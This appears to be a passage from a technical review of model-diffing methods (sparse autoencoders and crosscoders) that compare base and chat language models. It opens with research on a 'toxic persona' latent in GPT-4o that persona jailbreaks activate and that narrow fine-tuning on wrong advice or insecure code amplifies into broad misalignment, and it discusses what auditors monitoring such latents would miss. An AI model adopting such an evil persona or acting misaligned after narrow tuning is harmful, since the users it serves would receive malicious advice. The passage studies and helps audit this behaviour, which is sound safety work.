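On web text, latent 10 fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable people. One top example is a transcript of captured German airmen laughing about their attacks in the Second World War. The latent's decoder direction promotes words such as "killing" and "assault". In real chatbot conversations, the latent fires on offensive passages and jailbreaks.

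Wang and colleagues tested the latent on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without moral limits. They measured how well the latent's peak activation separates these prompts from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.96 against ordinary requests and 0.93 against other kinds of jailbreak. They call it the "toxic persona" latent because it responds more to a type of character than to a topic.

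#### Raising and lowering it

Steering the original GPT-4o towards latent 10 made it answer like a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models away from the latent suppressed their misalignment. The selection procedure favours latents with large steering effects, so the measured effect is probably somewhat inflated. The suppression is still good evidence that the misaligned models use this direction, especially because it worked in models trained on different subjects.

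Wang and colleagues also tested why training on wrong answers would raise the latent. They steered the original model towards the latent and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Raising the latent is therefore a quick way for training to reduce the loss on wrong advice, even when the advice is about car maintenance and never mentions villains.

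In mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, latent 10 was already clearly more active when 5% of the answers were bad, but misalignment did not appear until 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad.

To reverse misalignment caused by insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained the model on secure code for only 35 steps of four examples each (140 examples, although the paper's text says 120). Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned. The activation of latent 10 fell in both cases, but after the health advice it remained above its level in the original GPT-4o. The health-trained model also wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. A model can therefore answer the 44 prompts normally while latent 10 is still partly raised and some of the insecure coding remains.

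#### What this shows about quiet latents

All three checks indicate that the latent is intact in ordinary GPT-4o. Its direction can be found in the post-trained model with an SAE trained on the base model, persona jailbreaks activate it there, and steering with it produces the behaviour. The steering result is especially useful because Wang and colleagues obtained it before any extra fine-tuning, so training on bad advice cannot have rebuilt a lost path.

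An auditor should therefore not treat a latent's inactivity on ordinary prompts as evidence that post-training removed it. An unusual prompt, or fine-tuning on a few thousand narrow examples, may be enough to reactivate it. Safety training does not seem to prevent this. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. But when they used reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the normal one, so the effect of safety training may depend on the training method.

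The study does not establish that post-training made the latent less active. It compares post-trained GPT-4o only with further-tuned copies, and the latent may have been just as inactive in the base model on the same questions. Running the SAE on the base model with those 44 conversations would show whether it was.

Latent 10 also does not account for all bad behaviour. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, though steering with a satire latent did increase those errors. Some models that Wang and colleagues tuned on human-written answers gave a mix of malicious and incoherent replies, and latent 10 was not very active in these models. An auditor who monitored only this latent would miss such cases.

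Finding the latent also depended on knowing what to look for. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents using only the training examples, without the 44 test prompts, latent 10 came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents were in the top 100. Two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor who didn't suspect a toxic persona would have had to notice latent 10 among dozens of others that had also risen.

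### Six alignment algorithms and one anchor latent

If one kind of preference training weakened base latents more than another, a developer could consider that when choosing a method. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, June 2026) compared six methods on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, although the paper calls them base models.

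DPO and GRPO were introduced earlier. PPO is an older reinforcement-learning method, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference copy of the original model. ORPO adds a preference penalty to SFT, and KTO trains on single replies marked as desirable or undesirable.

Sinha and colleagues trained an SAE for each starting model and used it to read all its aligned versions. They followed one "anchor" latent per model, the one with the highest mean activation across the prompts. They left out special tokens, the opening positions of the chat template and positions where many prompts share the same token. They also say they chose anchors relevant to preferences, such as latents that separate preferred from rejected replies.

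ORPO clearly lowered the anchor's activation in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. KTO made the anchor's activation more variable and slightly raised its median in SmolLM. GRPO lowered the activation at one layer of SmolLM and raised it at another. The paper singles out no comparable shift from PPO, DPO or SimPO. It reports that ORPO lowered the anchor's median activation in Qwen by 400%, which is impossible for an activation that cannot be negative.

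Sinha and colleagues suggest that ORPO may aggressively weaken some of the original model's representations. Their scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, point to a simpler explanation and are shown below.

| Model | Score before ORPO | Score after ORPO | Anchor after ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 2.12 | Much lower |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 5.41 | Much lower |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | About the same |

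The anchor fell only in the two models that ORPO damaged. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, so the drop could result from general damage caused by overly aggressive training. DPO might have caused it too at the same learning rate.

Even without this problem, one latent could not support a conclusion about six algorithms, and the anchor is a poor choice. It has the highest average activation, so it probably fires on a very wide range of text, and a change in it is weak evidence about any particular concept. It also remained the most active latent on average in every aligned model, including those trained with ORPO. If ORPO lowered most latents by a similar proportion, the cause could be shorter activation vectors or a worse fit between the SAE and the damaged model.

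The description of the SAEs also contains errors. The stated dictionary has 4,096 latents, but the anchors are numbered 15132, 6910 and 10154. The stated training run of 200,000 tokens, in batches of 2,048, would take about 98 steps and end before the learning rate's 100-step warm-up was complete. These errors make it hard to judge how well the SAEs describe even the starting models.

The paper contains evidence against outright deletion. A linear classifier could still distinguish preferred from rejected replies in the ORPO models, with an accuracy of 79% in Llama (84% in the starting model), 85% in Qwen (89%) and 77% in SmolLM (77%). Most of the information about preferences was therefore still present, whatever happened to the anchor.

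Sinha and colleagues also trained crosscoders and concluded that DPO mostly rotates shared latents, while ORPO mostly weakens them. Between 94% and 97% of the latents in these crosscoders never fired, so the conclusion depends on the remaining 3% to 6%. The cutoff for counting a latent as specific to the aligned model also varied between runs. In all but one, the latent's decoder vector for the aligned model only had to be longer than its vector for the starting model. For ORPO on Llama, it had to be about 3.6 times as long, which makes latents in that run more likely to count as shared, regardless of what ORPO did to them.

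A fair comparison would tune the learning rates so that every method leaves the model equally capable. It would then report the change in every latent that fires often enough to measure, along with the SAE's reconstruction error on each aligned model. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no causal tests. Steering with the latents that weakened under only one method would show whether the models could still use them.

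## Ruling out latents that only appear to be new or changed

Crosscoder studies usually call a latent chat-only when its base decoder vector is very short or missing. But crosscoder training can shrink that vector to zero even if the base model has the concept, which makes a shared latent look as if chat tuning created it. Shared latents can also seem to rotate or grow when the whole representation has moved and no single concept has changed. Both errors can be detected by measurement.

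### Two rules for keeping a dictionary sparse

The L1 penalty, the last term of the crosscoder's training loss given earlier, keeps the crosscoder from using every latent on every token. For each active latent, it adds to the loss the product of the latent's activation, the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, and the constant λ.

BatchTopK has no such charge. For every latent *i* and every token *t* in a batch of n tokens, it computes the same product,

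$$v_{i,t} = f_{i,t}\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{base}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{chat}\rVert\right)$$

then keeps the n × k largest values in the batch and sets the other activations to zero. With k = 100, the average token has 100 active latents, but a complicated token may have 150 and a simple one 50. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a latent's activation no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

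The L1 penalty increases as latents activate more strongly, while BatchTopK limits the number of active latents. Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which penalizing activation strength makes a shared latent look new.

### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose tuning strengthened a concept from 0.4 to 1 along the same direction, and a crosscoder latent fires with activation 1 wherever the concept occurs. If its base decoder vector has length ℓ, the base model's part of the loss on each of these tokens is

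$$(0.4-\ell)^2 + \lambda\ell$$

The best length is 0.4 − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, zero is the cheapest choice:

| Base decoder length | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

The same calculation gives the chat decoder vector a length of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The latent's relative norm is then 1, which marks it as chat-only, although tuning only made the concept 2.5 times as strong. The correct relative norm is 0.8. The base model's 0.4 is now part of the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. BatchTopK does not penalize length, so the best base length remains 0.4.

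### Latent Decoupling

A crosscoder can also store one shared concept as two latents, one for each model. Suppose a concept has the value 2 and the same direction in both models. A single shared latent with activation 2 and decoder vectors of length 1 has a sparsity penalty of λ × 2 × (1 + 1) = 4λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with activation 2, have a total penalty of λ × [2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0)] = 4λ. Both solutions reconstruct the vectors exactly, so the L1 loss is the same for both.

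A shortage of latents can break the tie in favour of the pair. Suppose the concept occurs on recipes in both models, on chemistry questions only in the chat model and on gardening advice only in the base model. The dictionary could represent it in two ways:

| Solution | Active on recipes | Active on chemistry | Active on gardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three latents | Shared | Chat-only | Base-only |
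| Two latents | Chat-only and base-only | Chat-only | Base-only |

Both solutions have the same L1 penalty on every kind of text, but the two-latent solution leaves room in the dictionary for another latent. In that solution, the chat-only latent fires on recipes as well as chemistry, a problem called Latent Decoupling, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the base model lacks a concept it uses on every recipe.

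With BatchTopK, the two-latent solution uses two of the available activations on each recipe token, while the three-latent solution uses one, so training favours the shared latent if the dictionary has room for it. A chat-only latent for chemistry remains in either case, so BatchTopK doesn't solve the problem of old concepts that fire on new text.

### Latent Scaling

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model's activation vectors. Their method, Latent Scaling, multiplies the latent's contribution by a number β and finds the value that best fits the base vectors:

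$$\beta_i^{base} = \underset{\beta}{\mathrm{argmin}}\sum_t\left\lVert \beta f_{i,t}\,\mathbf{d}_i^{chat} - \mathbf{x}_t^{base}\right\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_t f_{i,t}\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{chat}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t^{base}\right)}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{chat}\rVert^2\sum_t f_{i,t}^2}$$

A second fit to the chat vectors gives β for the chat model, and the result is the ratio

$$\nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{base}}{\beta_i^{chat}}$$

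A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Dividing by the chat value gives the base β a scale. Even a new latent can have a base β slightly above zero, because its direction overlaps with those of other concepts.

In the shrinkage example, the chat decoder vector has length 0.5, so β is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.8 for the base model and 0.5 × 1 / 0.25 = 2 for the chat model. The ratio is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, which is the concept's true strength in the base model divided by its true strength in the chat model.

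Minder and colleagues repeat the fit with different targets to find out which artefact is responsible. For the error ratio, they fit to what remains of each model's vector after subtracting the contributions of all the *other* latents. If a latent has been shrunk, the missing part of its contribution is in this remainder. For the reconstruction ratio, they fit to the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's vector. A decoupled concept appears in this reconstruction because another latent represents it.

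The invented latents show how the ratios work. For the decoupled latent, assume three recipe tokens for every chemistry token.

| Apparently chat-only latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken concept | 0.4 | 0 | Complete Shrinkage |
| Decoupled concept, firing on recipes and chemistry | 0 | 0.75 | Latent Decoupling |
| Old concept, firing only on chemistry | 0 | 0 | Passes as chat-specific |

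Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The error cut-off is about as strict as a relative norm of 0.9, since both correspond to a base strength of one fifth, but it is calculated from the activation vectors instead of the decoder lengths. The chemistry latent passes because the base model has no activity along that direction on chemistry text. Latent Scaling therefore checks whether a latent is absent from the base model on the tokens where it fires, not whether the base model lacks the concept.

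### How many latents survived in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web pages and chatbot conversations. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active on an average token.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents, by relative norm | 3,176 | 134 |
| Of these, false by Latent Scaling (ratio above 0.6) | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |
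| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Of the 3,176 L1 latents that appear to be chat-only, only 13 have both ratios below 0.2, and 982 have both below 0.6. The cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 are stricter than 0.6, so between 13 and 982 latents pass, or at most 31%.

To compare equal numbers, Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Of these, 301 had both ratios below 0.2 and 2,035 had both below 0.6. BatchTopK therefore removed most of the false chat-only latents and found more real ones. The 134 latents with a relative norm above 0.9 are fewer than half of 301, so that count understates how many latents are largely absent from the base model on their own tokens.

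In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative norm correlates strongly with both the reconstruction ratio and the error ratio (magnitudes 0.73 and 0.87), so researchers can use it as a first filter. In the L1 crosscoder, selecting latents by relative norm gives a substantially different set from selecting them by error ratio. The L1 latents that the artefacts affected most were also the hardest for a language model to explain. Patching latents from each crosscoder into the base model's activations provided a further check on the ranking.

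The result holds for more than one training run and model. Minder and colleagues found both artefacts in a smaller L1 crosscoder that Kissane and others had trained independently on the same Gemma models. The share of false chat-only latents under L1 was 50% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 13% and 12% under BatchTopK, though the 12% is two latents out of 17. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK for this reason, but it scores each latent by its share of the total decoder length. A latent that is five times as strong in the tuned model scores 0.83 on that scale and 0.9 on Minder and colleagues' scale, so cut-offs from the two are not interchangeable.

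#### Old directions among the chat-only latents

Comparing the directions of latents can show that a seemingly new latent is an old concept used on new text, which Latent Scaling can't detect. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different text, which suggests that the two models represent some concepts identically but use them in different contexts.

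In the BatchTopK crosscoder, none of the 134 chat-only latents was within 26 degrees of any latent with a relative norm below 0.6. They are therefore not plain copies of old directions, but this search would miss a copy that had also rotated by more than that.

#### When BatchTopK finds nothing

Minder and colleagues also compared a chat model with a version tuned on medical text, and a reasoning model with a version given more reinforcement learning. With L1, more than 95% of the latents that appeared to be new were not actually new. With BatchTopK, no latents appeared to be new.

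Finding no new latents does not show that tuning added nothing. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that narrow tuning makes small, rare changes that contribute little to the reconstruction error, so the limited number of active latents goes to shared concepts. They add a loss term for the difference between the two models' vectors that only latents outside a designated shared group can reduce. Amplifying an old concept also produces a difference, so a latent found this way may not be new. They steer the base model with each latent they select to test whether that model already has the capability.

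### Latent Scaling without a crosscoder

The ratio needs only a latent's activations and direction, so a researcher can apply it to an ordinary SAE. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tried this on Gemma 2 2B. A low ratio picked out interpretable latents in an SAE trained on the chat model. But when they ran an SAE trained on the base model over the chat model's activations, they could not interpret the latents that the ratio marked as chat-specific.

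That result is disappointing for anyone looking for repurposed latents, because a base-SAE latent with a new firing context should fire on chat vectors but not on the base vectors for the same tokens. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the markers between turns may disturb the activation patterns, that the base and chat models may differ too much, or that the SAE may have been too small or undertrained. Wang and colleagues did find meaningful latents with a base SAE in GPT-4o, but they also filtered theirs by steering and trained the SAE only on pretraining text, while the Gemma SAE's training text included conversations.

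A low ratio could also arise because the base SAE fits the chat vectors poorly. Longer chat vectors can push many base latents over their thresholds, and these spurious activations would not match anything in the base vectors. Correcting for vector length and repeating the test with and without the turn markers would separate some of these explanations. Without these checks, a low ratio from a base SAE is a reason to inspect a latent but is not evidence that tuning gave it a new use.

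Dumas and colleagues had more success with an SAE trained on the chat vector minus the base vector for each token. The subtraction cancels out concepts with identical values in both models. The ratio is still necessary, because a concept that grows from 1 to 1.5 leaves a difference of 0.5. Its ratio of 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 shows that the base model already had the concept and tuning amplified it.

### Why latents exclusive to one model are hard to read

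Some latents are hard to interpret because each covers several unrelated concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic noticed this problem in frequently firing latents exclusive to one model. They defined a latent as exclusive if its relative decoder length was above 0.95 or below 0.05.

Their explanation is that latents compete for places in the dictionary. Suppose that representing a concept reduces the squared error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model. A shared latent then lowers the total loss by 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, while an exclusive latent of equal strength lowers it by 2. When places are scarce, an exclusive latent gets one only if it fires more often, which it can do by combining several concepts.

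In a test on synthetic data with known features, exclusive latents fired no more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 features. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive latents fired more often, even though there was still more than one latent for each feature. Real dictionaries probably have far fewer latents relative to the number of features.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserve some latents for shared concepts and lower the sparsity penalty on them, as described earlier with the sleeper agents. When they compared a base model with its helpful-only version this way, most of the latents exclusive to one model had a single clear meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

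Even after the fix, the base and tuned models had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents. In the synthetic data, this symmetry appeared when both models had the same features but activated them on partly different tokens. Near-equal counts are therefore a warning that many exclusive latents may represent old concepts in different contexts. Latent Decoupling would also produce matching pairs.

Shared and exclusive latents also compete under BatchTopK. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, is selected over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. They tried selecting the strongest latents separately for each model, which produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and did not increase the number of genuine chat-only latents.

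Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested Anthropic's fix on synthetic models whose differences were known. The models had 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. They compared a standard crosscoder, one with Anthropic's reserved shared latents, and their own design, which also reserves latents for each model. Their design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the other two, especially with small dictionaries, but it generally produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts.

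In that design, the researcher removes an exclusive latent's decoder vector for the other model, so the latent's relative norm can't show whether it is exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate the latent's direction, and steer both models. If both then behave alike, the latent is not exclusive. The same test would work on a base model and its chat version.

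### When the whole representation moves

Shared latents need their own controls, because an apparent rotation can come from the dictionary rather than from chat tuning. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders with different sparsity rules on the same models, layer and text. The base and chat directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 90% of shared latents in the L1 crosscoder and 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. A researcher who counted the remaining shared latents as rotated would therefore report 10% with the first crosscoder and 39% with the second.

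Equal decoder lengths alone are weak evidence that two directions match. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses decoder length to classify 18,940 latents as shared between two language models with different architectures, although the latents' directions in the two models have a cosine similarity near zero. Any count of shared latents should come with the distribution of their cosine similarities.

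A good reconstruction doesn't determine the decoder directions either. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* proves that in a linear autoencoder with perpendicular decoder vectors, rotating all of those vectors together changes every activation but no reconstruction. For example, 2 × (1, 0) and 1.6 × (0.8, −0.6) + 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) both give (2, 0). In a sparse dictionary, the L1 penalty favors the single latent because its activation is 2, while the other two sum to 2.8. Even so, fine-tuning the dictionary can rotate latents somewhat when the model hasn't changed. The control run described earlier, which continues training the dictionary on the base model and base data, measures the size of this rotation.

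The model itself may also drift. A whole representation can rotate without affecting the output if the weights that read it rotate to match. If the representation grows uniformly or shifts by a constant, unchanged latents can look amplified.

#### Comparing each latent with the typical one

The simplest control is to report each latent's change relative to the median change. If the median cosine is 0.85, a latent at 0.84 has changed by a typical amount, while one at 0.4 has changed much more. The comparison should use latents with similar firing rates, because rare latents have noisier directions. For changes in strength, the earlier correction for longer vectors serves as the control.

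The median can miss a rotation that affects only part of the space. Suppose tuning turned the directions for all languages together and left everything else alone. The median latent would not move, and the latent for French would look like a real exception. Checking the angles between latents helps, because if French and Spanish turned together, the cosine between them is the same before and after tuning.

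#### Aligning the two spaces

A more thorough control finds the rotation that best carries the base vectors onto the chat vectors, then measures what is left. Let each row of **X**ᵇᵃˢᵉ and **X**ᶜʰᵃᵗ hold the two models' vectors for the same token, after subtracting each model's own mean, which removes any constant shift. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis solves

$$\mathbf{R} = \underset{\mathbf{R}^\top\mathbf{R}=\mathbf{I}}{\mathrm{argmin}}\ \lVert\mathbf{X}^{base}\mathbf{R}-\mathbf{X}^{chat}\rVert_F$$

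The condition on **R** allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of (**X**ᵇᵃˢᵉ)ᵀ**X**ᶜʰᵃᵗ, a standard way to factor a matrix. If the factors are **UΣV**ᵀ, then **R** = **UV**ᵀ. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) uses this alignment to connect one network's classifier to another network's activations. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026), a study of aerodynamic data, divides the remaining mismatch by the size of the target:

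$$E = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{X}^{base}\mathbf{R}-\mathbf{X}^{chat}\rVert_F}{\lVert\mathbf{X}^{chat}\rVert_F}$$

A small E means the two models arrange their vectors in nearly the same way apart from the rotation. The researcher then compares each latent's chat direction with **d**ᵇᵃˢᵉ**R** instead of **d**ᵇᵃˢᵉ.

Aligning the base and chat models' activations can reverse the conclusion about which latents changed. Suppose chat tuning rotated most activation vectors by 37 degrees. A latent that went from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8 before alignment and 1 after it, so it only moved with the rest. A latent that stayed at (0, 1) has a cosine of 1 before alignment. The rotation would have carried it to (−0.6, 0.8), so its cosine after alignment is 0.8, which shows that it changed relative to the others.

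Fitting a rotation can also hide real changes. Gemma 2 2B's vectors have 2,304 entries, so the rotation has about 2.65 million adjustable numbers, enough to absorb some of what tuning did to individual concepts. The researcher should fit the rotation on many thousands of tokens of web text, leave out the few extremely long vectors, and compute E on other tokens. Reporting every latent's cosine both with and without alignment is also worthwhile.

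For most chat models, the rotation is probably close to zero. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane and Krzyzanowski took the successful transfer of base SAEs as evidence that base and chat residual streams are often extremely similar. Large drift is more likely when an old dictionary fails badly. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, standard fine-tuning pushed the FVU above 1, which means the old dictionary did worse than a constant guess and interpreting its single latents makes little sense.

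### Checklist

Each row gives a false reading, the sign that should raise suspicion, and a test.

| False reading | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Shrinkage makes an amplified latent look new | Error ratio of 0.2 or more | Retrain with BatchTopK and see whether the base decoder vector returns |
| Latent Decoupling splits a shared latent in two | Reconstruction ratio of 0.5 or more | Look for a base-only latent with the same direction, then retrain with BatchTopK |
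| An old concept on new text looks new | Both ratios are low, but the direction matches an older latent | Read both models with a frozen base SAE on that text |
| One exclusive latent covers several concepts | It fires far more often than shared latents, on unrelated text | Enlarge the dictionary or reserve latents for shared concepts |
| Two separately trained SAEs seem to contain different concepts | Many latents have no partner | Train another base SAE from a new random start and count its unmatched latents |
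| Growth or a constant shift looks like amplification | The median latent is stronger, or far more latents fire on all text | Subtract each model's mean and correct for vector length before encoding |
| Drift of the whole space looks like rotation | The median cosine is low, or related latents turned together | Align the two spaces and recompute the cosines |
| Extra dictionary training looks like rotation | Latents also turn when the model and text stay the same | Compare with a control run on the base model and base data |

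## Estimating how much of post-training is reweighting

After excluding false readings, we can measure how much of chat tuning reweights latents the base model already had as a share of the latents, of the change in the activation vectors, or of the change in behaviour. These shares can differ widely in the same model, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which share it refers to.

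### Three answers for one invented model

Suppose tuning strengthens 95 latents and adds 5 new ones. Counted by latents, 95% of the change is reweighting.

Reweighting's share of the activation change depends on which latents fire and how strongly. For example, on one token of a reply, ten of the strengthened latents fire, each with a strength 1 higher than in the base model, and one new latent fires with strength 3. If all their directions are perpendicular, the squared length of the change is 10 × 1² + 3² = 19. Reweighting accounts for 10/19 of that, or 53%.

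Now suppose the new latent makes the model refuse, while the strengthened ones only make it more polite. A researcher adds the strengthening to the base model's vector but leaves out the new latent. If this moves the next-token predictions a fifth of the way towards the tuned model's, reweighting accounts for 20% of the change in behaviour.

For a real model, let **δ**ₜ be the chat vector minus the base vector on token *t*, and let **δ̂**ₜ(S) be the part of that difference that a set S of latents reproduces. The shares of activation change and of behaviour are then

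$$A(S) = 1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}_t-\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_t(S)\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}_t\rVert^2} \qquad\qquad B(S) = 1-\frac{D(S)}{D(\text{none})}$$

D(S) measures how far the model's predictions remain from the chat model's after the researcher applies the changes to the latents in S.

Counting latents requires choosing a denominator. Most shared latents may not have changed at all, so a finding that 99% of latents are shared describes what tuning left in place and gives little information about how tuning changed the rest.

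### The counts for Claude and Gemma

The table gives crosscoder counts for two pairs of models. Lindsey and colleagues made the count for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Minder and colleagues made those for Gemma 2 2B, using the bands of relative norm described earlier.

| Crosscoder | Latents | Base-specific | Shared | Chat-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, L1 | 1 million | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) | About 99% | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) |
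| Gemma 2 2B, small, L1 | 16,384 | 98 (0.6%) | 14,652 (89%) | 265 (1.6%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, large, L1 | 73,728 | 1,437 (1.9%) | 53,569 (73%) | 3,176 (4.3%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, large, BatchTopK | 73,728 | 5 (under 0.01%) | 62,373 (85%) | 134 (0.2%) |

The Gemma percentages don't add up to 100 because some latents fall between the bands. An earlier, rougher count of the small Gemma dictionary gave about 225 chat-specific latents and 60 base-specific ones.

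All three Gemma crosscoders use activations from the same layer of the same two models, but their chat-specific share ranges from 0.2% to 4.3%. Artefacts of the L1 penalty explain much of the gap between the two large dictionaries. Minder and colleagues suggest that the small dictionary's share also differs because it has fewer latents available for rare concepts and because its training conversations lacked Gemma's turn markers, on which many chat-specific latents fire.

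The crosscoder's training text also affects the results for Anthropic's models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with its helpful-only version, both smaller relatives of Claude 3 Sonnet. When they removed the chat transcripts from the training text, the number of latents exclusive to one model fell by about 20%. A percentage measured with a crosscoder therefore depends on the dictionary and its training text as well as on the tuning.

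Counting latents also gives one that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that fires in every reply. For Claude 3 Sonnet, 0.9% of latents belong to only one model. If these fired ten times as often as shared latents, as such latents did in smaller related models, they would produce about 8% of all latent activations.

If only the latents outside the shared band are counted as changed, Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder has 11,355 of them, of which 134 (1.2%) are chat-only. Nearly all the others are between 1.25 and 5 times stronger in one model than in the other. This doesn't mean that 99% of the changed latents are reweighted old ones, because some latents between the bands may hardly ever fire, and others may be there only because the chat model's vectors are longer overall.

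### What the tail of rotated latents may mean

Most shared latents point in nearly the same direction in both models, but enough of them don't to affect the estimate, and some have negative cosines. Claude 3 Sonnet has a few thousand poorly aligned shared latents, roughly as many as it has latents specific to either model. In Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder, 39% of shared latents, or about 24,000, have a cosine of 0.9 or less.

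Lindsey and colleagues suspect, but did not investigate, that the poorly aligned latents are base-model concepts that the tuned model uses in a new way. If they are right, these latents count as reweighting. The team also takes close alignment as a sign that a latent performs the same function in both models. This is a larger inference, because later layers can use an unchanged direction differently after tuning.

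Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the link between rotation and low cosines on synthetic data. They created two sets of activations from known features and gave the shared features different directions in each. Larger rotations spread the crosscoder's cosines further toward low values. So rotated features can produce a tail of low cosines, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

A tail could also form without any concept rotating, because a crosscoder latent can combine different concepts that the two models represent on the same tokens. Suppose that on the marker before a reply, the base model represents "a new speaker begins" as (1, 0), while the chat model instead represents "answer as a helpful assistant" as (0, 1). These are different concepts, and tuning created the second. A single latent can still reconstruct both vectors, with (1, 0) as its base decoder vector and (0,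 1) as its chat decoder vector. Its relative norm is 0.5 and the cosine between its decoder vectors is 0, so it looks like a shared latent that rotated by 90 degrees.

As with Latent Decoupling, the L1 penalty is the same for one merged latent as for two separate ones, while BatchTopK favours the merged one. BatchTopK could therefore hide some new concepts among the shared latents, which would fit both its short list of chat-only latents and its larger tail. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it also fits Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' finding that shared latents with low cosines often fire on a single token, where two unrelated concepts could most easily coincide.

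To check a latent in the tail, a researcher can look for its base direction in the chat model's activations in other contexts. If the chat model still produces (1, 0) when a new speaker begins in a play or an interview, the old concept has not rotated, and (0, 1) represents a different concept.

### How much of the activation change is reweighting?

Researchers have paid less attention to the share of activation change than to the latent counts. Minder and colleagues report that, on held-out text, their BatchTopK crosscoder explains 88.1% of the variance in the base model's vectors and 87.0% in the chat model's. Neither figure measures how much of the *difference* between the models the crosscoder explains. If tuning's changes made up a tenth of the chat vectors' variance, they could in principle all lie within the 13% that the crosscoder misses.

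Galichin and colleagues come closer with their frozen base SAEs. On tokens where the two models' vectors differed most, the SAE's squared error on the chat vector was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared length of the change. If the SAE had reconstructed the base vectors perfectly, its latents would account for 30 to 70% of the change on those tokens. Because its reconstruction was imperfect, the true share is higher if the SAE makes much the same error on both vectors, since the errors cancel in the difference, and lower if the two errors are unrelated.

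Even an exact figure could overstate reweighting. With tens of thousands of base latents available, an SAE can approximate a new direction by combining several old ones, and the calculation would count that as reweighting. If all the vectors grew by the same factor, the calculation would also count that growth entirely as reweighting, even though no concept would have become stronger relative to the others.

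### Patching latents into Gemma 2 2B

The best evidence about behaviour from a chat model is a patching experiment by Minder and colleagues, who built a hybrid of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The base model processes the text up to layer 13, the researchers edit the resulting activation vectors, and the chat model's remaining layers predict the next token from the edited vectors. If the edit supplies everything that tuning changed up to layer 13, the hybrid predicts exactly what the chat model predicts.

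To edit the vector for a set S of latents, one replaces what each latent contributes in the base model with what it contributes in the chat model:

$$\mathbf{x}_S = \mathbf{x}^{base} + \sum_{i\in S} f_i\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{chat}-\mathbf{d}_i^{base}\right)$$

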